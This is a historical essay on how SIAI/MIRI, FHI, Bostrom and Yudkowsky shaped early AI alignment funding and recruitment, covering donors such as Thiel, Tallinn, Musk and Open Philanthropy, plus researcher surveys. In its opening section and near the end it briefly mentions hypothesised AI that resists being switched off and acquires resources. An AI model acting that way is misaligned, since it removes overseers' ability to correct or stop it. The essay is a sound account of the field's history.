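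The second part deals with AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. It covers machines that resist being switched off, the tendency to acquire resources, and the difficulty of "aligning" an AI's values with human ones. It cites *Superintelligence* at least six times, as well as several MIRI reports. But it also quotes an earlier AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and justifies the research by comparing it to home insurance, which homeowners can sensibly buy even if they think a fire is unlikely, as long as the chance is not negligible. A researcher who thought Bostrom was probably wrong could therefore accept the argument.

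Neither institute was on the scientific committee, but people who had worked with them helped choose the problems that the letter recommended. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed the conference among its own activities, reporting that it had helped organize the event and helped write the technical agenda. János Kramár, who had a major part in the agenda's first draft, had been a visiting fellow at SIAI in 2010 and ran two MIRI-affiliated workshops in 2014.

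Bostrom saw a drawback in the letter's breadth. When Khatchadourian asked about researchers' growing interest in practical matters such as privacy and driverless cars, Bostrom said he feared that it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". He added that building bridges to people who worked on such things might be useful.

### How much was due to the book?

A 2009 meeting at Asilomar in California offers a rough comparison. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, gathered AI researchers there to discuss the long-term future of AI, including an intelligence explosion. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was uncomfortable saying he was 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. But most participants were skeptical, and some worried that the meeting would cause needless alarm. Bart Selman, who ran the panel with Horvitz, summed up the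 mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

Horvitz and Selman both served on the committee for the Puerto Rico conference, and Selman spoke in the same session as Bostrom. The outcome was very different, but the book was only one of the things that had changed since 2009. FLI and the Cambridge centre had started, and deep learning had begun to work. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all the colleagues he talked to had seen unexpected progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher who would attend the Puerto Rico conference that January, said it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before machines could describe the content of a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that could caption a photograph "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw, but conceded that human intelligence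 might work in the same way.

The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it suggests that the idea of an intelligence explosion was not enough by itself, because the researchers at Asilomar had already heard it and were mostly unconcerned.

The book's effect on Bostrom's standing is easier to see. By 2015 he was traveling nearly every month to give talks, including at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington. He spoke at the United Nations on 7 October, according to Sandberg, and the *New Yorker* published Khatchadourian's profile of him on 23 November. Khatchadourian wrote that the book was not meant to be deeply original, and that Bostrom had brought the rigor of analytic philosophy to a "messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. Khatchadourian gave SIAI a single sentence and mentioned Yudkowsky only as its "primary founder", without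 naming him. Readers who first learned of the subject from the profile would naturally have thought of it as Bostrom's.

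## What moved the funders

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were giving money to SIAI years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk was already worried about AI. Of the funders who mattered most to AI alignment's early growth, only Open Philanthropy was still undecided when the book came out, and it later spent more on the problem than any of the others. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky had known SIAI's arguments for seven years by then, and he later explained at length why he changed his mind. His case lets us roughly compare how the two institutes influenced one person.

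### Peter Thiel, who wanted AI sooner

Thiel co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, he offered $100,000 in February 2006 to match other people's gifts to SIAI, and put up half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. He also joined the institute's advisory board. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes a later event at which he promised to match his guests' gifts to SIAI and seven other unusual organizations, up to $1,000 per guest for each organization. With about 200 guests, he would have given SIAI at most $200,000 under this offer. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 in gifts from his foundation.

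He gave his reasons at the second Singularity Summit, in September 2007, in an interview for Reason's *Technology Is at the Center*. He called SIAI "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". His rule was to give to causes that would benefit everyone but that no market would pay for, usually because the benefits were 20 to 40 years away. Companies could not wait that long, he said, and governments and universities found such work too unconventional. These reasons explain why he preferred neglected causes, but not what convinced him that this one was important.

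Thiel did not sound frightened. When the interviewer asked about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted people to give up AI research because it was too dangerous, Thiel replied that if virtuous people stopped, evil ones would carry on, and that the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". He would not put a probability on machines overtaking people, but he said that nobody in the early 20th century could have put one on a communist revolution either, and that people would have done well to worry about it.

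New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of a talk in which Thiel remembered SIAI as a utopian project to speed technology up, with a little care. By 2015, he said, it had turned into something like an "escapist Burning Man camp" whose members wanted to slow AI down. His account of the early SIAI is retrospective, but it agrees with the 2007 interview, and SIAI was still planning to build an AI itself when he began giving. In an exchange posted as *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, someone asked him whether he was as afraid of AI as Musk. He answered that he favored technology in all its forms, though the arrival of general AI would be like aliens landing. The person who posted it took him to think that such AI was very distant.

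Thiel's gifts show that SIAI could raise money, but they are poor evidence that it could persuade a donor that AI was dangerous. FHI can't take credit for his support, since FHI was only months old when he made the 2006 offer and worked mainly on other subjects. His gifts probably mattered most because they supported SIAI while Yudkowsky wrote the essays that won over its next large donor.

### Jaan Tallinn, who read everything

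Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype, had sold his shares by 2007 and was looking for something to do. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", which predicts that civilization will end in less than thirty years. Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 other articles and posts, so Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, put them in order and format them for his phone. He spent most of a year reading them. Then he emailed Yudkowsky, met him for four hours in a Panera Bread near San Francisco, and wrote SIAI a check for $5,000.

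In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (Effective Altruism Global, 2018), Tallinn said he was most persuaded by the idea that an AI could improve itself over and over. He knew that I. J. Good had stated it in 1965, but he had read it in Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He tested arguments the way he tested programs, by looking for bugs, and found none in this one. He was willing to do this for people he called "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute", regardless of their credentials.

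Fortune (2020) reports that investing in DeepMind first prompted Tallinn's concern, but DeepMind was a new company in January 2011, and by then he had been reading Yudkowsky for several years and had met him. Tallinn's own account is much more likely, and it makes him the clearest case of a large donor whom SIAI convinced. FHI deserves a little credit because it had started Overcoming Bias, but the argument that convinced Tallinn was Yudkowsky's presentation of Good's idea.

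Tallinn was persuaded that AI was dangerous, but he explains in *Existential Risk* that he also looked for the area where his own efforts would make the most difference. He thought inequality and global warming were important, but that he could not change much about them. In 2007 hardly anyone was funding work on AI risk, so a programmer with a few million dollars could make a large difference to it.

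Tallinn also lent the cause his reputation. He said at the 2018 event that programming had given him a name people trusted, and that he could attach it to arguments he believed but others would not take seriously on their own. His example was Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had heard the arguments about existential risk many times. Price wrote in the *New York Times* that he began to take them seriously because someone with a practical record in software did. In 2012 he and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees, and Tallinn contributed nearly $200,000 at the start. SIAI's argument thus reached Cambridge two years before *Superintelligence* was published, and Tallinn, a Skype engineer, gave it the respectability that SIAI lacked.

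This worked less well on rich people. Tallinn says in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* that he talked to about a thousand billionaires, which must be an exaggeration, with very little success. He adds that Musk and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, became interested "completely independently of me". This is good evidence that he didn't persuade them, since he had good reason to claim the credit.

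By 2018 he had given more than $600,000 to MIRI and more than $310,000 to FHI, which he called "the most interesting place in the universe". He was supporting 11 organizations, hoping that one of their approaches would work. He began giving faster in 2017, partly because he thought money might become meaningless once machines reached human level. As of April 2026, his direct gifts to MIRI totaled $1,631,447, within $5,000 of Thiel's.

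### Elon Musk's $10 million

In January 2015, Musk gave FLI more than Thiel and Tallinn combined had given SIAI and MIRI, and his gift funded FLI's first grant round.

Musk has given no account as detailed as Tallinn's or Karnofsky's. Fortune traces both Musk's and Tallinn's worry about AI to their investments in DeepMind, which fits the evidence better for Musk than for Tallinn. Hassabis, who was building AI, seems to have prompted Musk's worry two years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared.

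The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the best claim to have turned Elon Musk's worry about AI into a donation, because it invited him to speak, had a plan for a research program and could take the gift. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both attended its Puerto Rico conference, but so did dozens of AI researchers, and there is no way to tell whose presence mattered to him.

### Why Karnofsky held out until 2014

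Open Philanthropy deliberately gives great weight to its leaders' judgment, so Karnofsky's opinion of AI risk largely decided whether the foundation would fund work on it. His 2016 Open Philanthropy document *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how that opinion changed.

Holden Karnofsky first heard about the alignment problem in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. People around SIAI, such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, introduced him to Yudkowsky's views. He enjoyed discussing them, and he agreed that extremely powerful AI was possible, that it could change society as much as anything in history, and that there was no particular reason to assume its goals would match human values.

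But Karnofsky felt unqualified to judge whether the danger was serious, so he looked at who else took it seriously and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He concluded that the experts probably had strong objections he hadn't heard, because they weren't bothering to reply to a group most people found silly. SIAI's behavior made this easier to believe, since its staff seemed to think they might build a general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Many of SIAI's supporters told him that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made it the best charity. SIAI rejected that reasoning and had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for it, but for some time Karnofsky thought it was his main disagreement with SIAI's supporters.

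In 2011, as GiveWell began to consider more speculative causes, Karnofsky looked harder for the objection that experts had not spelled out. He thought he had found it in the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do, while an agent acts on its own to reach a goal. Karnofsky thought SIAI was assuming, without good reason, that advanced AI would be an agent. He also guessed that people would generally be able to see how an AI reached its answers. Friends with technical jobs found the idea of a tool natural, and none of the SIAI supporters he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were more likely. He made this a central argument of his 2012 critique, along with SIAI's lack of impressive endorsements and achievements.

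He recognized only later that his position had a weakness. If experts never examined SIAI's arguments, no one could tell from their silence whether they had a devastating reply or had never thought about the matter. SIAI could hardly settle this by writing more, since the experts were not reading its work.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in SIAI's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. He also kept questioning MIRI directly. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's record of the conversation, he asked MIRI's staff whether their mathematics was likely to directly affect how AI turned out, and whether they were trying to reach the right people.

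In January 2014, the month he opened a formal investigation of AI risk, Karnofsky talked to Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again. According to Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he began by telling them that he cared about global catastrophes and saw no sharp line between these and existential risks. He later named this conversation as one that had changed his mind about how the main staff at MIRI and FHI reasoned. He had come to see that they did not rely on infinitesimal chances, and could usually give positive reasons for thinking that the important scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

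By June 2014 he was leaning toward funding. He wrote that he was trying to find out whether so few people worked on the problem because there was good reason to wait or because it was being neglected. He guessed it was neglect, and hoped to make the cause a priority if he was right. *Superintelligence* came out in Britain the following month. He had skimmed it before its release, so it may have influenced this guess, but the investigation had been under way for months.

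Karnofsky writes that "the most dramatic update" came from the publication of Bostrom's book and the reaction to it. The reaction seems to have mattered more. He had found the book's message "very similar" to what MIRI had been saying without much success, though clearer and more careful, and he would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Some AI researchers criticized the book, but Karnofsky did not find their objections convincing, and he saw none of them use his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

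That last report undermined Karnofsky's old assumption that experts had a well-considered reply to SIAI's argument, since people cannot have such a reply to points they have never heard. The book in effect tested the assumption by putting the argument, in Bostrom's words, before the experts whose silence Karnofsky had been trying to interpret, and the strong objection he expected did not appear.

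Karnofsky paused his investigation when he heard about the upcoming conference in Puerto Rico, and the foundation planned to send representatives. He thought the open letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But the reports he heard from the meeting, together with everything else he knew, convinced him that the experts had no unstated argument against worrying.

By early 2015, Karnofsky thought the risk was real, but he still had to decide whether the cause needed Open Philanthropy's money. The book, the letter and Musk's gift might have drawn so much attention that it was no longer neglected. That year, Open Philanthropy examined FLI's call for research proposals, decided to help fund it, and hired Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, to survey the field. Karnofsky also changed his estimate of how soon AI might transform society. In 2016 he argued publicly that reducing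 the risk was an outstanding opportunity for donors. He wrote that September that his change from skeptic to advocate had been a major factor in the foundation's decision to take on this work.

### How fair the comparison is

Karnofsky heard much the same argument from MIRI and from Bostrom. He resisted MIRI's version for years and changed his mind soon after Bostrom's appeared. This timing is evidence for Bostrom's influence, but it is weaker than it first seems because the two versions reached Karnofsky under different conditions.

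Karnofsky read *Superintelligence* after seven years of thinking about the problem. He already accepted the basic logic and lacked only evidence about what experts thought. Someone who picked up the book in 2014 without that preparation might have put it down. He also already knew of Bostrom, because the people who told him about SIAI had pointed him to "Astronomical Waste", an essay of about five pages in which Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk does more good than anything else. Karnofsky used it as an example of the thin, abstract reasoning that put him off. When he tried such arguments on friends, they generally found them crazy but hard to refute. The backing of an Oxford philosopher was therefore not enough on its own to convince him.

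Karnofsky's main technical objection was also getting weaker because of changes in AI that had little to do with Bostrom or MIRI. He had assumed that tools would be easier to build than agents and that people would be able to inspect how the tools worked. Progress in deep learning made him doubt that people could see how such systems reached their answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding what it does, suggested that an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool.

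Karnofsky says that MIRI also dealt with some of his criticisms, particularly its lack of focus, and he came to think better of the wider community it belonged to. He praised Shulman's reasoning in particular. He was also reading about the history of ideas, and noticed that thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham had often used simple arguments, which people around them found repugnant, to reach conclusions that now look farsighted. This made him less suspicious of strange conclusions in general. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and thought that his changing social circle had a relatively minor influence on him.

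All of these changes pushed in the same direction over the same two or three years. Karnofsky ranks the reaction to the book first. His ranking deserves respect because he wrote it only two years later and could check it against what he had published in 2011, 2012 and 2014. But he was already investigating the cause, leaning toward it and talking to MIRI. Without the book, he would probably have reached the same view perhaps a year or two later, when other researchers began to speak up. That delay would still have mattered to a field with so little money.

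Without SIAI, Karnofsky might never have opened an investigation, or might have read *Superintelligence* as one interesting book among many. He does not choose between the institutes. In 2016 he wrote that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the problem than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. He also credited the community that had first told him about the problem with "genuine early insight" and a major role in getting others to take it seriously.

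His testimony supports crediting Bostrom with making the argument respectable better than almost any other evidence, since he says in effect that he knew the argument and was waiting for respectable people to react to it. It also casts some doubt on how much that kind of credit is worth. One lesson he drew was that he had misread what missing endorsements meant and should pay less attention to them in future. By his own later standards, he should have taken SIAI's argument more seriously before anyone respectable agreed with it.

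### What each institute received

Tallinn, FLI and Open Philanthropy all gave to both institutes. The figures below come from Sandberg's history of FHI, the article about Tallinn, and two versions of MIRI's donor list.

| Funder | To MIRI | To FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, by 2018 | More than $600,000 | More than $310,000 |
| FLI | $250,252 in all until the early 2020s | $1.8 million to FHI's researchers in the 2015 round |
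| Open Philanthropy, 2016–2018 | $500,000 (2016) and $3.75 million (2017) | £1.6 million (2017) and £13.3 million (2018) |
| Open Philanthropy, all years | $15.9 million by April 2026 | £14.9 million in two major grants |

FHI received much more money than MIRI from FLI and Open Philanthropy in the years just after *Superintelligence*. Its researchers won about seven times as much in FLI's first round of grants as MIRI received from FLI in total, according to the earlier version of MIRI's *Top Contributors*. By the end of 2018, Open Philanthropy had awarded FHI nearly $20 million at the exchange rates of the time, more than four times what it had awarded MIRI.

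The gap later narrowed. Open Philanthropy also granted MIRI $2,652,500 over two years for general support and $150,000 for a program to retrain people for work on AI safety. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the foundation's total for MIRI at over $14.7 million by July 2022. Sandberg writes that a large part of FHI's largest grant, £13.3 million, remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had too few administrators to handle hiring even before the freeze. FHI's grants also paid for work on biological risks and other subjects, so they overstate what it received for AI.

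These sums are a poor measure of how much each institute had influenced the funder, because a grant pays for future work. A funder can become interested in a subject because of one organization and still think that another will do the next piece of work better. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, about twice as much as it has given MIRI in all, though OpenAI did not exist when Karnofsky changed his mind. MIRI told its supporters that the foundation's 2016 grant was "not a full endorsement", and that the two disagreed on several points about MIRI's research at the time.

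A grant to an organization also doesn't show that the organization persuaded the donor. SIAI's writing persuaded Tallinn, who then spread his money across many organizations, including FHI. Musk gave to FLI, which asked for proposals and chose among them, so FHI's $1.8 million reflects how FLI and its reviewers judged the proposals and isn't evidence of who had worried Musk. That round also included money from Open Philanthropy.

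MIRI also raised money from its readers and supporters, which FHI mostly did not. By April 2026, 4,872 people and organizations had given to MIRI. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $5.4 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists first an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021, and Open Philanthropy second. The rest of the list runs roughly from largest donor to smallest, so the investor has probably given MIRI more than Open Philanthropy has. MIRI's donor lists don't explain what persuaded these donors, but MIRI evidently raised large sums without the approval of an academic institution.

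Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since expanded its AI safety funding well beyond the two institutes. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*, an online compilation, estimates that it has directed $336 million to AI safety since 2014, out of more than $4 billion in grants, with about $50 million of that in 2024. These numbers are rough, as the same page lists the foundation's annual spending on AI safety as $65 million and scores the quality of its own entry on the foundation at 55 out of 100. If the total is about right, MIRI and FHI together received roughly a tenth of it. Karnofsky has left the foundation and joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* (2025).

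## What moved the researchers

Grants could build a research field only if able people wanted to work in it. The researchers' motives are harder to trace than the donors', because there are many more researchers and few have explained publicly how they started. The most detailed evidence is a survey from September to November 2020, in which Open Philanthropy asked people what had led them toward "longtermist" work, which aims to protect or improve the very long-run future. In practice this mostly meant reducing the risks from advanced AI, preventing biological disasters, or recruiting people into effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

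### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the survey and 217 replied, according to its account of the method. That is a very high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, though it helped that each respondent got $200 to keep or give to charity. Advisers in each field suggested whom to invite. As a guide, the foundation asked them to think of people so promising that the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep that person in the field. Rose (2021), who ran the survey with a colleague, reports in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 39% had a doctorate or were working toward one, and that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

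The questionnaire began with open questions about people's lives since the age of 11. Respondents listed anything that had raised their expected good effect on the world above that of siblings or classmates with similar abilities, so FHI and LessWrong appeared alongside answers like "my mom". They then picked the four factors that had mattered most. About 62% of the 867 picks were not specific organizations, writings, discussion groups or people.

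Respondents then rated a list of 34 influences connected with effective altruism. An influence earned 1 point from each person it had "slightly helped", 3 from each it had "helped", and 10 from each it had "helped a lot", an answer each respondent could give at most three times. It lost the same number of points for hindering someone. If a person ticked two answers, Rose averaged them, so "slightly hindered" (−1) and "helped" (3) came to 1 point. An influence's final score was its share of everybody's points. Respondents also named the three influences on the list that had helped them most.

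Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Did respondents choose from the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | An influence's share of the 867 picks | No |
| Mentions | The share of respondents who brought up an influence anywhere in their open answers | No |
| Impact points | An influence's share of the points | Yes |
| Top influences | An influence's share of the choices of the best three | Yes |

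The list had a large effect on the answers. Open Philanthropy came first or second when people chose from the list, but 13th or 15th in the open answers. Respondents had a reason to favor it, because it knew who had written each reply and might one day fund some of them. Local groups did much better in the open answers. Rose suspects that some people, when asked whether an organization had helped them, answered whether they liked it, but also thinks the list may have reminded people of real influences they had forgotten. Rose recommends giving the four measures about equal weight.

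The foundation also gave each respondent a numerical weight, based on its advisers' guesses about how much good that person's career would do. Someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. The published conclusions rely mainly on the weighted results, so they partly reflect whom a funder thought important. The weighting helped OpenAI, whose employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer well.

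### How Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their institutes did

Both sides of the argument can find support in the results. Rose lists the influences that did best across the measures as FHI, Bostrom's works, Yudkowsky's works, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the works of the philosopher Peter Singer. Rose puts LessWrong, OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in a second tier because they did as well on some measures but worse on others. Rose doesn't rank the influences within either tier, so the lists don't show whether Bostrom's writing mattered more than Yudkowsky's.

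FHI placed higher as an organization than MIRI, which is in neither tier, but the way the foundation divided the credit put MIRI at a disadvantage. Bostrom and his institute had two entries on the list, while the influence of Yudkowsky and his institute was split among his own writing, MIRI, LessWrong and CFAR, which had taken over SIAI's rationality courses. LessWrong itself had two entries, one for the years before 2017 and one for the years since, when a new team ran it. When a respondent named a workshop or summer program that MIRI and CFAR ran together, each got half the credit. Rose cites these programs as one reason CFAR is in the second tier.

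Adding these entries together might put the SIAI side ahead, but a fair total would be hard to reach because FHI had a part in starting LessWrong, and SIAI can't take credit for everything its former projects did after becoming independent. The results suggest that Yudkowsky's writing influenced these people more than MIRI did as an organization. Bostrom and FHI both did well.

The differences could also be quite small. CFAR came fourth and FHI fifth in the unweighted count of top factors, although fewer than 16 people had listed either of them. The highest-scoring influence got about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest, and none got more than 10% of the total. Before the survey, the foundation had thought that a few influences might be more than 100 times as important as the rest.

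Conversations mattered more than books and essays. Among the top factors that Rose could categorize, about 30% were people the respondent had dealt with directly, about 15% were pieces of writing, and about 40% were organizations. These figures may understate the influence of writing, because someone who read *Superintelligence* and then spent a year arguing about it with a friend might well have listed the friend.

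### Who is missing

The foundation chose people whom it or its advisers already knew, so the respondents were not a random sample of the field. Some advisers worked at organizations on the list, and leaders of MIRI, FHI and CFAR were among those who commented on the survey's design. None of this means that anyone cheated. Many respondents worked on biological risks, policy or recruitment rather than alignment research.

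The survey's timing probably favors Bostrom. The foundation wanted people who had come to its attention since mid-2017, and half of those who answered had first encountered these ideas in 2015 or later. Rose thinks most of the influences they reported took effect between 2015 and 2018. *Superintelligence* was new then, while Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences in 2009. The foundation would usually not have invited someone whom SIAI recruited in 2008 and who was already well known by 2017.

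The survey also leaves out people who heard the arguments and walked away, which matters for judging MIRI because Open Philanthropy had accused it in 2016 of putting mainstream researchers off. Influences associated with the rationalist community around LessWrong drew negative reactions more often than the others did, a faint sign of the same problem, but these complaints came from people who had stayed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, likens some outsiders' suspicion to what people feel toward "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". No one has counted how many researchers reacted like this, so we can't subtract them from the number the institutes won over.

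The survey also reached few machine-learning researchers outside this community, since the foundation avoided inviting people who would find its questions strange. Many outsiders cared about the subject by then. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences, and a strong majority thought AI safety research should be a priority. Some may have been thinking of accidents with driverless cars. We can't tell from their support whether Bostrom, Yudkowsky or their own experience with unreliable software had persuaded them.

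### Bostrom at second hand

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked survey respondents how they had first heard of effective altruism or related subjects such as rationality and existential risk. About 4% named a class at school or university, and fewer named Bostrom's work. In 36% of cases, another person, such as a friend or partner, had played some part in the introduction, but no single person had introduced more than two respondents.

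Bostrom's works therefore did well mainly because they influenced people who had arrived by another route. This fits Karnofsky's experience, since he had known SIAI's arguments for years before *Superintelligence* came out. Yudkowsky's writing probably brought in more newcomers. A somewhat larger share of the foundation's respondents had arrived through LessWrong or his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, than in a broader survey of effective altruists that year.

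Some people got Bostrom's argument from a popular blog, *Wait But Why*, whose articles on superintelligence drew on his work and on that of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his optimistic forecasts about AI. The foundation had left the blog off its list of 34 influences and later called it the closest thing to a surprise in the results, though it was important to only a few respondents. Respondents named the blog as their introduction about half as often as they named Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. Some who named the blog had read its article on careers and not the ones on AI.

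A survey like this is much better at recording who passed an idea to a researcher than who originated it. A reader who learned about superintelligence from *Wait But Why* would have credited the blog, and Bostrom would have received no points. Other people on the list must have lost credit in the same way. Anyone who credited *Superintelligence* for an idea that Bostrom took from Yudkowsky gave Yudkowsky no points, and a student who changed course after a call with 80,000 Hours might never have known where her adviser got the argument.

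### Eleven routes into the field

Nonlinear interviewed eleven people about how they had entered AI safety. One of them, Vael Gates, preferred not to be called a safety researcher.

| Person | What drew them in | Programs or materials from SIAI/MIRI or FHI |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Shovelain | The SL4 mailing list, including Yudkowsky's posts, around 2003 | SIAI fellowship |
| Ramana Kumar | Yudkowsky's Sequences | MIRI workshop |
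| Alex Turner | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, then *Superintelligence* | MIRI's research guide |
| Stephen Casper | Effective altruism, then *Superintelligence* | None mentioned |
| Scott Emmons | Singer's *Practical Ethics*, *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours | None mentioned |
| John Wentworth | His own interest in the nature of agents, and MIRI's essays on the same subject | MIRI summer fellowship |
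| William Saunders | Early writing on rationality and effective altruism | MIRI summer fellowship, FHI internship |
| Ondrej Bajgar | *Wait But Why*, then unease at AI conferences | FHI research scholars program |
| Vael Gates | Stuart Russell's research center at Berkeley | None mentioned |
| Dan Hendrycks | A philosopher's book on morality, and advice to go into AI | None mentioned |
| Ethan Perez | 80,000 Hours, then a paper on AI safety | None mentioned |

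Three of the eleven researchers credit *Superintelligence* and three credit Yudkowsky's writing, with Turner in both groups. Turner was already doing a doctorate in AI when he read the book in 2017, and it led him to change his research topic and supervisor. It also led Casper to move from biology to statistics and machine learning. The two researchers who became interested earliest credit Yudkowsky, and their interest began years before Bostrom published the book.

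MIRI looks better here than it did in the foundation's survey, because four of the eleven researchers went through its programs or SIAI's. Kumar was writing a doctorate on computer-checked proofs when he attended a MIRI workshop. He found collaborators there, and one of the projects that followed won a grant from FLI. DeepMind was setting up a safety team at about that time and hired him in its second round. He had already got the idea that AI might be dangerous from the Sequences, but the workshop helped him get a job working on it.

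*Wait But Why*'s popular account of Bostrom's argument convinced Bajgar that AI would be enormously important, but he responded by studying machine learning, not safety, and took a job at IBM. Only after going to the big AI conferences did he begin to worry that the field was moving fast and ignoring the long-term effects. He then joined FHI's program. The same account may have led some other readers to build AI without ever turning to safety.

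Eleven people are too few to support percentages, and Nonlinear warns that they were not a random sample. All of them knew something of effective altruism or the rationalist community, so the group was close to both institutes. Even so, three of them did not name Bostrom, Yudkowsky or either institute when describing how they got into the field.

### Later surveys

The field has grown so much that the people working in it in 2020 are now a small part of it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. It also reports that over 60% of the several hundred people the foundation surveyed named a specific recruiting or training project among the most important influences on their careers.

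That second survey, from 2023, allows the most direct comparison between Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Without seeing a list, 329 people named the four things that had most influenced their careers. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%. Yudkowsky's writing got 11%, Bostrom's writing 4% and FHI 3%. That is 37 people for Yudkowsky's writing and at most 21 for Bostrom's writing and FHI together, since some may have listed both.

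This is good evidence of Yudkowsky's lasting influence, but it does not show that he mattered more when the field was forming, because the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. By then *Superintelligence* was at least six years old and Oxford had frozen FHI's hiring, which would have reduced FHI's score. But Yudkowsky's essays were even older, so age alone can't explain why people named his writing three times as often as Bostrom's. The foundation again found its respondents informally, partly through the organizations whose influence it was measuring.

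Other recent surveys asked alignment researchers what they think, not what brought them into the field. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes about 125 alignment researchers who answered questions in 2024 about their personalities, politics and views of the field. Most were under 30, so they were at most 20 when *Superintelligence* was published, and about 60% had been involved for less than two years. They were most enthusiastic about testing AI models and examining the models' inner workings, and much less keen on theoretical research, including work on corrigibility, the shutdown-button problem that MIRI helped to define.

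*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) likewise reports researchers' opinions, gathered in interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, including which work would most reduce existential risk and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. A group can get people interested in a subject even if they later prefer other methods, so the lack of enthusiasm for theory in AE Studio's survey isn't evidence against MIRI's influence on the people who started the field.

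### What leading researchers have said

Jan Leike, who led alignment teams at DeepMind and then OpenAI, became interested in the safety of general AI around 2012, while he was a master's student wondering what to do with his career. That was too early for *Superintelligence* (2014) to have prompted his interest. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he says only that he had been "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". He doesn't name SIAI or LessWrong, but they had produced much of what was then online about the subject, so he may well have read some of it.

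Leike does name one influence, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could produce what it observes, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions it predicts will earn the most reward. No real machine could do this, but people can prove theorems about it. That appealed to Leike at a time when nobody knew how to build a general AI, and he went to study under Hutter, who had also supervised Shane Legg of DeepMind.

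After that, Leike worked with MIRI on a variant of AIXI that could learn to predict agents like itself. AIXI assumes that a computer program could simulate its surroundings, but no program can simulate AIXI, so the model breaks down if one AIXI meets another. He also did what Wiblin calls a "brief postdoc" at FHI, and was still a research associate there when Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed him for *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. By then he had given up theory for experiments because, he explains, deep learning had begun to work and researchers could make steady progress by building real systems and watching them fail. The two institutes gave him colleagues and a job, and may have given him the original idea, but he became an experimental researcher because of progress in AI.

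Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before starting the Alignment Research Center, also had ties to both institutes. Filan (2021) introduced him as a research associate of FHI, and he wrote a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky in 2013. He very likely knew both groups' arguments well, but these ties don't show which group, if either, first interested him.

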